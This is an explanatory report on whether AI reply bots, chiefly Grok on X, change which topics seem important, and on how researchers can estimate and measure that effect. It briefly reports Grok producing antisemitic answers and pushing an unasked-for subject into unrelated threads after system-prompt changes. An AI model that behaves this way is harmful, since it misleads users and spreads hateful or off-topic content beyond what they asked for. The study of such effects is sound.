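# Can AI Reply Bots on Social Media Change Which Topics Seem Important? Estimating and Detecting the Effect

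## What AI reply bots are and what agenda-setting means

An AI reply bot is a social media account that publicly answers users' questions. Its answers are written by a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. The platform runs the account itself or allows another company to run it. The best-known example is Grok, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI built and put on his platform X, formerly Twitter. Users tag @grok under a post to ask whether the post is true or what it means, and the answer appears in the public thread.

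In the study of mass media, agenda-setting is the effect that attention to a topic has on how important people think it is. Researchers first documented it for newspapers and television news. Reply bots also give attention to topics, since every answer mentions some and leaves out others, and they do so on a large scale. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling Grok in the last week of August 2025. Researchers have mostly studied whether such AI answers are accurate or shift beliefs, as Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Asking Grok*. Whether a reply bot changes which topics seem important is a separate question, because an answer can be accurate and change no one's beliefs but still get readers thinking about a subject they hadn't had in mind.

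### How a public reply bot works

An exchange begins with the prompt post, a user's post that contains the bot's handle. Mei and colleagues sampled 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025. The prompt post was also the root post, which starts the thread, in 6% of them. It replied directly to the root post in 37% and came further down in 57%. Bobek and colleagues found more thread-starting prompts, about a fifth, in a sample that covered all languages and Grok's first months as a public account, March to May 2025. In both samples, most people called Grok into a conversation that already had a subject.

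The platform's software then assembles the model's input, which includes the thread and search results. Some users in Mei and colleagues' sample wrote only "@grok" under a post and expected information about that post, which makes sense only if the model receives the surrounding conversation. xAI published Grok's instructions in May 2025, and a Chinese reprint, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), lists the chat assistant's tools, which could search the web and posts on X and analyse individual X profiles.

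Those published instructions are system prompts. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the operator writes and the software places before every request, typically to fix the tone and length of answers and how the model should treat sources. Users do not type it and normally do not see it. For the question of topics it matters a good deal, because it is common to every thread. A search result about, say, a trade dispute can bring that dispute into one answer, while a sentence about it in the system prompt can bring it into thousands of unrelated answers on the same afternoon. (xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for one of Grok's faults in 2025.)

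Outsiders can read some of these instructions but cannot be sure they are current. In September 2026, xAI (now named SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub) still offered a public folder of prompts for the @grok account, but had last updated it on 18 November 2025. Earlier, in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the company had blamed a run of antisemitic answers on a line in the system prompt that appeared nowhere in the history of the published versions.

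The model uses the thread, search results and system prompt to write an answer, and the account posts it. Bobek and colleagues measured a median delay of 2.68 minutes between the prompt post and the reply. Many requests get no reply. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that mentioned it, so a count of requests overstates the number of answers by more than half.

Once posted, the bot's answer is an ordinary post. Kirschenbaum (2026) stresses in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* that other users can like, respond to or repost a Grok reply, and that it can then appear in the feeds of people who never opened the thread. Mei and colleagues observed that users also quote old Grok answers in new arguments without calling the bot again.

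An exchange from November 2026 shows the steps together. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk replied to a meme about slavery and "white guilt" and tagged Grok to ask whether its claims were true. Grok rated them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered yes, quoted several of the account's earlier posts, and added in a further reply that Musk had responded to and reposted the account before. The other user's question moved the subject from the history of slavery to Musk's associations, but the bot seems to have introduced the history of earlier contacts. Measuring a reply bot's effect on the mix of topics requires separating these two contributions, which can be hard within a single thread.

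How much a bot can choose the topic depends on what users ask. Mei and colleagues classed 51% of exchanges as general information-seeking and 21.7% as fact-checking, with some exchanges in both classes. In a fact-check, the user has already named the claim, so an answer that keeps to it adds little. Other requests leave the choice of topic open, as when some users asked Grok to describe trends on X or summarize what people across the platform were saying about an event. Such an answer is an agenda cue, a sign that other people are paying attention to a topic, which a reader may take as a reason to think it important.

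### Public replies and private chats

Most AI assistants on social media answer privately instead. Meta AI on Instagram, for example, replies in a one-to-one conversation, so any topic it brings up reaches only the person who asked. X also offers Grok privately, through a button on each post that opens an explanation for the user and a separate tab that works like any other chatbot. Only Grok's public replies reach bystanders who didn't ask for them.

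The public setting also makes the bot easier to study. Companies release few logs of private chats, but anyone with access to X's data service can collect @grok's replies. *@GrokSet* (2026) covers 182,707 threads with about 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025. Mei and colleagues and Bobek and colleagues took their samples from X's data service.

### Where reply bots operate in late 2026

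Grok remains the main case. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reports that X restricted in-thread requests to paying subscribers on 12 March 2026, with plans starting at about $8 a month. Free users kept the private tab. Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* reports the same change and says the free feature had become "a cornerstone of the X experience". The November exchange about Musk shows that the account still answers in public threads, but both askers may have been subscribers, so it is unclear whether the paywall still stands. The large samples of Grok's replies all date from 2025, when anyone could call the bot, so their request volumes could be well above those of late 2026.

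In January 2026, xAI also stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Grok Bot, a newer product with a confusingly similar name, is an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its owner in the background. In October, Hutchinson's *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* (2026) reported that it could now search and analyse posts on X, so a user can have it follow a breaking story or send a weekly roundup of an industry. The company released version 1.0 on 2 November, and SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) presents it as a teammate for office work in Slack and Microsoft Teams. A weekly roundup may well influence what its recipient finds important, but Grok Bot is not a reply bot in the sense used here, because the roundup goes to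 the person or team that ordered it.

X also hosts AskPerplexity, an account from the search company Perplexity that users can tag in the same way. Bobek and colleagues list it as available in 2026. They removed its replies from their data and leave open whether people use it the way they use Grok.

In May 2026 Meta began copying the public format by testing an account called @meta.ai on Threads, its rival to X, in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* quotes Meta's own sample question, why people are talking about the World Cup this month, which is almost by definition a request for an agenda cue. A later Engadget report, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, describes the private version as open to every Threads user and the public one as still in testing. Users in the five countries could mute the account's replies but not block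 the account. The account also publishes its own posts. Meta's system chooses their subjects without a user's prompt, so it has a wider choice of topics than a bot that only answers.

The Chinese platform Weibo has a different design. From 2024, influencers with verified accounts could turn on an AI agent that replies to comments under their posts. The replies appear from the influencer's account with an "AI Agent" tag beside the name. A model developed by Weibo writes them in a style learned from the influencer's older posts. The agent chooses which comments to answer without being tagged, and the influencer can turn it off but cannot edit or approve its replies. Because the agent replies under the influencer's own posts, the influencer has usually already set the topic.

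Willison (2026) complained in February of unofficial "reply guy" tools, which let private accounts post bland AI-written comments under other people's posts. In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that automated their replies with chatbots, according to Fernandez (2026) in *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*. These accounts could also change the mix of topics in a thread, but they pass as people, and readers may treat a human-looking comment differently from an answer by a labelled machine. AI text also reaches X users through Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. Automated writers produced about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. A researcher who compares threads with and without Grok has to account for all this other machine-written text.

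### Agenda-setting and its neighbours

The political scientist Bernard Cohen described agenda-setting in 1963, before the term existed, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what the politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the campaign coverage in nine news sources that served the town, including local newspapers, *The New York Times*, two news magazines and two television networks.

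They then ranked five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights) by how much coverage each got and, separately, by how many voters named it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.967 for prominent news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Each rests on five issues, measured once in one town, and compares voters as a group with the media as a group rather than following individual readers. Editors may also have covered what already worried their readers, or both may have responded to the same events. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect. The study's lasting contribution was a method for comparing the attention a source gives to each topic with the importance the public assigns to it.

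A reply bot does not fit this scheme neatly. A newspaper shows all its readers the same front page, and the voters of Chapel Hill mostly saw the same few front pages. Grok writes a separate answer under every prompt post, for whoever is in that thread. A topic can gain wide attention through the bot only if it recurs across a great many answers or if a single answer spreads far beyond its thread.

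Four terms from this literature are easy to confuse, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a user asks a reply bot why rents have gone up, and the answer mentions immigration.

Salience is how important or prominent a topic seems to a person or a public. An answer about immigration has raised the topic's salience if a reader later names immigration among the country's main problems and would not have done so otherwise. Framing is the choice of which side of a topic to stress. An answer that treats immigration as a matter of housing supply leads readers to think about building permits, while another might lead them to think about border security. Priming is a change in the standards by which people judge something else, as when a reader who keeps coming across immigration starts to judge the president more on immigration and less on the economy. Persuasion is a change in belief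 or attitude, and it has occurred if the reader comes to favour lower immigration because the answer argued for it.

Scholars define these concepts differently. McCombs later treated much of framing as a second level of agenda-setting, in which the media raise the salience of particular attributes of a topic. Many researchers regard priming as a consequence of increased salience. For estimating a reply bot's effect, the important step is to separate salience from framing and persuasion, because a bot can raise a topic's salience with a sentence that takes no position on it.

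### The dispute over Grok's influence

Kirschenbaum, who teaches English and artificial intelligence at the University of Virginia, makes the strong case for influence. The essay calls Grok an "epistemic weapon", a phrase the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses for practices such as lying and gaslighting, and describes it as an instrument for maintaining a "consensus reality" on X. Much of the argument concerns truth and bias, but part of it is an agenda-setting claim, though the essay doesn't use that term. Kirschenbaum observes that users call on Grok under breaking news, and that the answer then takes up space in the conversation and draws attention whether readers accept it or scoff at it. Scoffing can even help spread the answer. After a Grok reply rated Musk a better role model than Jesus in November 2025, people shared screenshots as a joke, and *The Washington Post* and *The Atlantic*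 covered the episode.

The essay combines this with a second mechanism, ranking. Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok would read every post on X, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show each user. That could shape attention to topics more than any number of replies. But ranking is a different process, so evidence that it steers attention would not show whether the replies do. Kirschenbaum's figure of at least a quarter of a billion daily users on X may also be too high. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) cites the analytics firm Similarweb's estimate of 125 million daily users in January 2026, though that covers only mobile devices.

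Researchers who counted views found that AI replies often reach few people. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views and suggest that Grok may work "more as a private resource than as a broadly visible public intervention". A summary of *@GROKSET* calls the AI "socially ignored", because people read its replies but seldom like or repost them.

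The two sides look at different replies. Kirschenbaum's examples are known because they spread, while the median describes a typical reply, which hardly anyone outside the thread sees. A few widely shared answers could make up much of the total audience without changing the median. A small audience per reply can also add up over millions of replies. Both sides are guessing about salience, since neither Kirschenbaum nor the teams that counted views asked any reader of a Grok reply which topics seemed important afterwards.

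## Defining the effect: attention to a topic, apart from what is said about it

A reply bot's topic effect is the change in a topic's salience that the bot causes simply by mentioning it. Its content effect is the change in beliefs or attitudes caused by what the bot says about the topic. The two effects are hard to separate because nobody can mention a topic without saying something about it. Any sentence about immigration, for example, will sound at least slightly worried, reassuring, or dull. To estimate the topic effect, a researcher therefore has to choose a reference text to treat as neutral, and the estimate holds only relative to that text.

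### Three versions of a reply

Suppose researchers randomly assign readers to one of three versions of the same thread. The bot's reply leaves the topic out in one version (no mention), includes the neutral reference text in another (neutral mention) and argues for a conclusion about the topic in the last (slanted mention). "Slanted" covers true statements as well as false ones, so a correct debunking of a rumour counts as slanted. Afterwards everyone answers one question about how important the topic is and one about what they believe. If S is the average answer on importance and B the average answer on belief, then

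topic effect = S(neutral) − S(none)

content effect = B(slanted) − B(neutral)

Two differences remain. The first, S(slanted) − S(neutral), is the extra importance that comes from the wording, for example when an alarming sentence makes a topic seem more pressing than a flat one does. The second, B(neutral) − B(none), is the change in belief from mentioning the topic neutrally. It should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the reference text was not neutral.

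Many experiments have no group that reads a neutral mention of the topic. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) discusses a common survey design in which only the treated group reads about, for example, a politician's corruption. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of the information with the effect of being prompted to think about corruption.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) state this problem in general terms in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They split a text into the attribute of interest, a, which is either present (1) or absent (0), and all the remaining language, c. The isolated effect of the attribute is the average of Y(1, c) − Y(0, c), where Y is a reader's response and c follows the same distribution in both terms. In ordinary text, the distribution of c differs between passages with and without the attribute. For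 example, funny passages in film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so a plain comparison of funny and unfunny passages counts some of the effect of optimism as an effect of humour.

This method is hard to apply to topics. Lin and colleagues have to assume that the rest of the text never determines whether the attribute is present, but a sentence about visas and border crossings is about immigration even if it never uses the word "immigration". The practical solution is to confine the topic to one replaceable sentence in the reply.

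An earlier paper, *Text-Transport* (2023), estimates the "natural effect" of an attribute, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. For Grok, that would be the effect of mentioning immigration the way Grok actually does. This is closer to what users see, but the operator can't use it to decide whether to reword those sentences or leave them out.

### A correct debunking that raises concern

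The two effects can differ in direction. For example, a bot might respond to a rumour that a city's tap water contains lead by correctly saying that every test last year was within the legal limit. The neutral text is "The city publishes its tap water tests every month." The figures below are invented.

| Version of the reply | Call tap water an important local issue | Believe the rumour |
|---|---|---|
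| No mention | 8% | 30% |
| Neutral mention | 11% | 30% |
| Correct debunking | 12% | 18% |

The content effect is a fall of 12 percentage points in belief, the result a fact-checker wants. The topic effect is a rise of 3 points in the share of people who call tap water important, and the wording of the debunking adds 1 more point. Researchers who measured only belief would judge the reply a success and miss the increased attention to tap water in the city.

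*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from an experiment during the 2017 French presidential campaign. The experiment randomly assigned 2,480 voters to read nothing, misleading statements about migrants by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same points, or the statements followed by the figures. Reading both raised the share of correct answers by 31 percentage points on a question about how many refugees were men and by 26 points on one about how many migrants worked. It also raised the share of voters who intended to vote for Le Pen by 5 points, from about 37%, as much as reading the statements alone did.

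The team's explanation is that any text about migrants makes immigration seem more important, and that voters who are thinking about immigration lean toward the candidate who campaigns on it. The results for the group that read only official figures partly fit this explanation. Support for Le Pen in that group did not change significantly overall, but rose by 5 points among voters who had overestimated unemployment among migrants, even though the true figures should have reassured them.

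The role of salience is still an inference here, because the main outcomes were votes, policy views and factual knowledge, not how important people found immigration. The team became more cautious about it between the 2018 draft, which called salience "the main channel", and the version published in 2020, which attributes "at least part of the effect" to it. The 5-point rise is also statistically significant only after adjusting for how people had voted before. The group that read nothing was not a clean no-mention arm, because the survey's introduction said it was about attitudes toward immigrants, and everyone had to guess the unemployment rate among immigrants before reading anything. If all four groups already had immigration in mind, the experiment would understate a topic effect.

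### Choosing the neutral text

In the tap water example, suppose the researchers had chosen a different neutral sentence, "Many residents have been asking about the tap water." This sentence also takes no side on the rumour, but it is an agenda cue, and perhaps 14% of its readers would call tap water important. The topic effect would then be 6 points instead of 3, and the debunking would seem to lower concern by 2 points relative to the neutral sentence. The total difference between the debunking and no mention would still be 4 points. The choice of neutral sentence changes only how much of that total is attributed to topic and how much to wording, so readers can learn little from a published topic effect unless they know which neutral sentence was used.

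Researchers who study persuasion use "neutral" loosely. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the control group read one-line statements without arguments, such as "The penny should stay in circulation" and "Social media are making people stupid," which the paper lists as neutral texts. These statements are suitable for measuring how much arguments add to a bare claim, but they would be poor reference texts for measuring a topic effect because each one takes a position.

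Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, propose a way to make the result depend less on one person's choice of sentence. They argue that researchers who don't know which placebo (the irrelevant text a control group reads) is right should average over many. They had the language model GPT-2 write 5,000 placebos and used them in two experiments with 2,975 participants. The same approach would work for neutral mentions: a team could write a hundred plain sentences about tap water, give each reader one at random and report the average. Someone would still have to decide what goes into the pool, but others could inspect it, and the spread of results across sentences would show how much the wording matters.

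### Compared with what?

The no-mention arm also needs a definition, because readers who don't see the bot mention a topic see something else. In the earlier example, a user asks why rents have gone up and gets an answer that mentions immigration. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 13% of the thread's readers then name immigration as an important problem.

If the bot had not replied, the figure might be 10%, which makes the effect 3 points. If it had kept to the question and discussed interest rates and building permits, the figure might be 9%, because those subjects would have taken up some of the readers' attention. The effect is then 4 points. If another user had answered instead, the figure might be 12%, since people arguing about rents bring up immigration too. The effect is then only 1 point.

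Each comparison suits a different decision. A platform deciding whether to run a bot needs to know what would happen without one. This is hard to estimate because removing the bot would also remove many of the prompt posts, which put topics in front of readers even before the bot replies. An engineer writing the bot's instructions needs the comparison with a bot that answers only what was asked. That comparison holds the user's question constant, so the difference comes from what the bot added. It is the most useful of the three for determining whether a bot changes the mix of topics by its own choices.

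Comparing a bot's reply with a human's suits someone who wants to know whether machines are worse than ordinary conversation, and this kind of comparison is common in research on persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of that research, describes a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who read no article agreed with a claim, against 47% of those who read a human-written article. An AI-written article that brought 45% to agree would have an effect of 21 points compared with no article, but minus 2 points compared with the human-written one. For reply bots, the comparison with a human reply also changes both the text and the label on the account, so researchers who want to know which one matters have to show the same text under both labels.

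### Four outcomes

"Which topics seem important" can refer to at least four measurable things, and a bot could affect one without affecting the others.

What people post about is the easiest sign of attention to observe, because researchers can count posts before and after a reply without surveying anyone. But people also post about a topic to mock it, and a few heavy users can shift the count by themselves. Replies that argue with the bot about immigration also count as posts about immigration, so some increase is almost automatic.

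Surveys usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. This is close to what McCombs and Shaw asked in Chapel Hill, and decades of results exist for comparison. The question can miss small effects, because a reader can come to think immigration matters more and still answer "inflation". *Projecting Tomorrow's Challenges* (2025) also objects that research on agenda-setting confuses importance with urgency. Someone may consider pensions more important than this week's strike and still name the strike.

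What people think others care about can differ from what they care about themselves. A bot that summarizes what X is talking about gives direct evidence of other people's concerns, so perceptions of those concerns could well change before anyone's own priorities do. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* comes close to measuring both. For seven days in October 2021, it asked 352 Dutch news consumers each day for the most important issues facing the country and, separately, the most important issues in the news. Its hypotheses about voice assistants were not supported, but people who got their news from Google Assistant were less likely to agree with one another on the country's main issues than people who used Facebook or a news website. The researchers grouped participants by the channel they already used, so the assistant may not have caused this difference.

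The remaining outcome is which topics journalists and politicians take up. They are few, and many of them watch social media for work, so one widely shared reply could reach the news even if the average user never sees it. Measuring this takes separate data. *The Interplay of Agenda Building and Agenda Setting* (2026) used government briefings for the policy agenda, news content for the media agenda and a survey for the public agenda. *Social bots as agenda-builders*, a study of the 2022 elections in Ohio, tracked campaigns, newspapers, the public and suspected bots separately across 935,021 tweets. It tested whether changes in one group's posts helped predict later changes in another's, and found that the suspected bots' posts helped predict the tone of campaign messages, negative tone most strongly. However, those accounts were not reply bots, and the finding concerns tone rather than topic.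 One group's posts can also predict another's without influencing them, if both groups react to the same event at different speeds.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user tags the bot under a post about an alleged assassination plot, and it replies, "I can't discuss that." A keyword count would record no mention of the topic, but readers will probably still take the reply to be about the plot. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that carry a given label from the effect of the feature as readers experience it. Salience depends on what readers experience, so researchers should have people judge whether a refusal is about the topic. A refusal may also hint that the subject is sensitive, making it seem more important than a plain sentence would. That added importance comes from the wording and should not be counted in the topic effect.

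Another user asks what matters in the coming election, and the bot lists five issues. If a survey lets each person name only one most important problem, the shares add up to 100% in every arm, so the effects on all topics must sum to zero. The five listed issues can all gain only if unlisted ones lose. This limit doesn't apply if people rate each issue separately. To isolate the effect of including immigration among the five, researchers could replace it with another issue, such as transport, and keep the other four. They would also have to vary the order, because listing an issue first also signals that it is important. This would measure the effect of listing immigration instead of transport, which may differ from the effect of listing it instead of health care.

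Sometimes the user asks about a topic directly, as in "What are people saying about immigration?" A bot that answers only what was asked would also mention immigration, so the topic effect is zero relative to that bot. The effect could still be positive relative to no reply, because a bystander who scrolls into the thread may not have had immigration in mind, even though the asker did.

### Can an account that only answers set an agenda?

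Defenders of reply bots can argue that the whole question rests on a mistake. The argument has three premises:

1. The bot posts only when a user calls it.
2. The user's request fixes the topic of the answer.
3. An answer on a topic already under discussion does not make that topic seem more important.

If all three hold, the bot cannot change which topics seem important.

The claim that the bot posts only when called is true of Grok's public replies but not of Meta's account on Threads or Weibo's agents. Even Grok leaves many calls unanswered, and if it answers calls about some topics less often than others, the mix of topics changes without the bot adding anything.

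Requests also don't fix the topic as firmly as they would have to for the argument to hold. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting*, a study of Google search during the 2020 US election, found that adding a specific topic to a query usually changed the topics of the results, but in some cases had little effect. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with an AI companion for a month and found that control of the conversation shifted between the person, the AI and the two together. A public reply is much shorter than a month of chat, so this second study is only weak evidence about Grok.

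The best evidence for the defenders comes from Norway, where the communication researcher Stefan Geiß compared chatbot answers during the 2025 election campaign with search results and news sites. With ordinary queries, the chatbots stressed much the same issues as the news, suggesting that a bot mostly repeats an existing agenda. But when queries included personal details such as the user's job or ideology, the answers shifted markedly toward other issues. Even a bot that follows the news can also bring a national issue into a thread about something else.

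The claim that an answer adds nothing to a topic already under discussion is the weakest, because it treats the asker as the only reader. Everyone else who sees the reply sees the topic mentioned once more, and people who see it as a repost may be encountering the topic for the first time. A similar argument would imply that newspapers don't set agendas either. EBSCO's guide to agenda-setting notes that most of what the media publish originates elsewhere, and that the media sift, select and organize it. For half a century, researchers have credited newspapers with setting agendas because of that selection.

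The argument gives good reason to expect each reply to have only a small effect, at least where users ask narrow questions, as in a fact-check, but it doesn't prove that a reply bot has no effect.

### People and bots as one actor

Everything so far assumes that we can separate the user's contribution from the bot's. In May 2026, Spiro Kiousis, Josh Anderson, Phillip Arceneaux and Qiuyue Cho-Li questioned this kind of separation in an essay called *The agenda game*. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications (2026), in *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals*, the essay proposes treating AI systems and the people who use them as combined entities that affect the salience of topics. Kiousis and his colleagues write that AI "troubles the core concept of the actor" in agenda-setting theory, and describe AI systems as companions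 "of variable loyalty to human designers". The essay is conceptual and reports no experiment.

On this view, the treatment becomes the whole exchange, so the researcher would compare readers who saw both the prompt post and the reply with readers who saw neither. It would no longer matter which account raised immigration first, and the argument that the bot only answers would fail, because the same actor controls both accounts.

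Geiß's results show why that can be sensible. Suppose an answer about rents mentions immigration only because the user identified as conservative and the bot tailored its answer accordingly. If either the personal detail or the tailoring were removed, the mention would disappear, so each seems responsible for the entire effect, and any division of credit between them is a convention. Geiß writes that users and chatbots "co-create" an entry point into partisan news diets.

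By contrast, Camaj and colleagues, in a 2026 model of agenda-setting, treat AI systems as autonomous agents alongside human ones. *Puppets or partners?* is closer to the joint view. It describes "cyborg propaganda", in which verified people post messages written by an AI system, and argues that such campaigns exploit a gap in laws that sort accounts into humans and bots. A labelled reply bot fits those laws better, though the label can disappear when a user pastes the bot's answer into their own post.

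The joint view has a drawback for anyone who wants to change the bot. If the unit is the whole exchange, an estimate can't show whether a new instruction would reduce the effect or whether users would have raised the same topics anyway. The joint view also leaves out the company, which can change the mix of topics through the system prompt even when users' questions stay the same.

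## Measuring which topics the bot adds to the conversation

A topic's added topic share is its share of the bot's replies minus its share of the posts that prompted them. If immigration comes up in 12% of replies and 9% of the posts that prompted them, its added topic share is 3 percentage points. A bot that kept to users' questions would score close to zero on every topic. The measure covers only the text of the exchanges, not how readers react to it.

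Replies and prompts come in pairs, so researchers can also count pair by pair. Out of n pairs, let g be the number in which only the reply mentions the topic and d the number in which only the prompt does. All other pairs cancel out:

added topic share = (g − d) / n

Suppose a bot brings immigration into 400 of 10,000 exchanges and drops it from 350 others in which the user had raised it. The added topic share is half a percentage point, but the bot changed whether immigration came up in 750 exchanges. Bystanders in the 400 threads saw a topic the user hadn't asked about, and the 350 omissions in other threads did not undo that. Researchers should therefore publish g and d along with the difference.

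### Sampling and labelling the pairs

The usual way to collect pairs is to find the bot's replies and trace each one back to its prompt. X's data service limits how many posts a single search returns, so Bobek and colleagues searched for Grok's replies minute by minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They looked up each prompt and the post that the prompt responded to. They started with 452,045 posts and ended with 169,137 complete pairs, after dropping pairs with a missing post, threads that Grok had started, and replies by other automated accounts.

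Each of these choices can shift the mix of topics. Users may delete posts about some subjects more often than others. When Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve their Grok replies after 48 hours, 15% were unavailable, usually because the prompt was unavailable too. Taking the same number of posts from every minute can also shift the mix, because it gives a quiet minute the same weight as one during breaking news. Mei and colleagues instead spread 500 conversations a day over the hours in proportion to the previous week's traffic, but a fixed daily number still underweights days when requests surge.

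Many prompts also cluster under the same few posts. About four-fifths of Bobek and colleagues' prompts replied to an existing post. There were 69,157 such posts, so each drew about two prompts on average. Viral posts draw far more. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a public dashboard that, since March 2026, has listed the posts with the most English-language fact-check requests. If fifty answers about one viral video are counted as fifty independent observations of the bot's habits, the margin of error will be too narrow.

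Researchers then label the topics in the prompt and in the bot's reply. A prompt such as "@grok is this true?" names no topic, so they have to label it together with the post it refers to. Otherwise, almost any answer will appear to add a topic. Bobek and colleagues gave their labelling model, Google's Gemma 3, one earlier post as context, using the root post when they had it. This can produce errors deep in a thread. If the root post is about a football match, a later comment turns to immigration and a user tags Grok under that comment, the model's only context is the football post, so the bot seems to have introduced immigration. Mei and colleagues kept the root post, the post directly above the prompt, the prompt and the reply, which is enough context to avoid this mistake in most threads.

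The subtraction can't be done with topic labels for whole threads. *@GrokSet* sorts its threads into 1,112 topics, including Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety, but treats each thread as a single document. Its topic counts therefore can't show whether Grok or a user brought up a subject. The dataset keeps the identity of each post, so another team could label the prompts and replies separately.

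### Correcting for mislabelled posts

Nobody can read 169,137 pairs by hand, so a language model usually does the labelling, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it finds a topic that is there. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no mention when the topic is absent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard relation between these rates and the share that the model reports:

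measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example with 10,000 pairs, exactly 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replies are about immigration, so the bot does not make the topic more common on balance. The labelling model detects the topic more easily in replies, which tend to name their subject in full sentences, than in short, slangy prompts. It also wrongly labels more replies as being about immigration, because longer texts contain more words that could mislead it.

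| | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration posts the model finds, out of 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 910 (91%) |
| Other posts it wrongly labels immigration, out of 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 180 (2%) |
| Measured share | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Corrected share | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Immigration's measured share is 8.9% in prompts and 10.9% in replies, which suggests that the bot adds 2 percentage points. The corrected share is (0.089 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 10% for prompts and (0.109 − 0.02) / 0.89 = 10% for replies, so the excess disappears.

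The false excess arises only because the model's error rates differ between prompts and replies. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery with the same statistical problem, shows that when the error rates are equal, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the model had labelled replies as badly as it labelled prompts, a true excess of 2 points would have appeared as 1.6 points.

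It is therefore a mistake to estimate one set of error rates for all posts and apply it to both sides. In the example, the average sensitivity would be 85.5% and the average false-alarm rate 1.5%, and the "corrected" excess would grow from 2 points to 2.4. In a worse case, Fiedler compared two language models' answers to test questions and found that a shared set of error rates produced an estimate with the wrong sign and little apparent uncertainty.

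Researchers estimate the error rates by labelling a sample of posts by hand, and the sample must be large. With 500 hand-labelled prompts and 500 hand-labelled replies, only about 50 of each would be about immigration. The corrected added topic share in the example would then be zero, give or take about 2.5 points, which is too imprecise to tell a real two-point excess from none. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,000 hand-labelled prompts, as many hand-labelled replies, and many more than 10,000 pairs.

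Rare topics are even harder to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false alarms cause most of the error when a category is rare. If a topic appears in 0.5% of posts and the model wrongly labels 1% of the rest, about two-thirds of the posts it flags will be mistakes. A new conspiracy theory that a bot had just begun to spread would have this problem. Having people read every flagged post may be better in such cases.

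### How a bot brings topics in

A bot can add topics by raising subjects nobody asked about, choosing particular examples and comparisons, and answering some requests but not others.

In one exchange in *@GrokSet*, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in some vaccines. Grok said they were usually mild, but added that some studies suggest thimerosal may be more toxic in combination with methylmercury, a different compound that the user hadn't mentioned. The user then asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and Grok's answer brought in fish and shellfish. Methylmercury counts as Grok's addition in the first exchange, but the subtraction attributes it to the user in the second because it appears in the user's follow-up question. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing every reply with what users had written before the bot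 first replied, or by analysing only the first exchange in each thread. A subject that users didn't ask about can also recur across unrelated threads, as one did during Grok's fault of May 2025.

Examples and comparisons are less conspicuous. A user who asks whether a new tax is unusual could get a comparison with Sweden or with Venezuela, and either one answers the question. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) provides the best evidence on this kind of selection. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models, including Grok 4, to answer 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, at several lengths. They checked each answer against a list of 243 arguments written by a professional debater. Even with room for 1,000 words, no model made more than 58.4% of the arguments. At limits of 50 to 200 words, Grok 4 left out 29% of the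 arguments every time, and it made only 16.5% of them in at least half its attempts at every length. Grok's public answers are also short, so it has to leave out most of what it could bring up about a subject.

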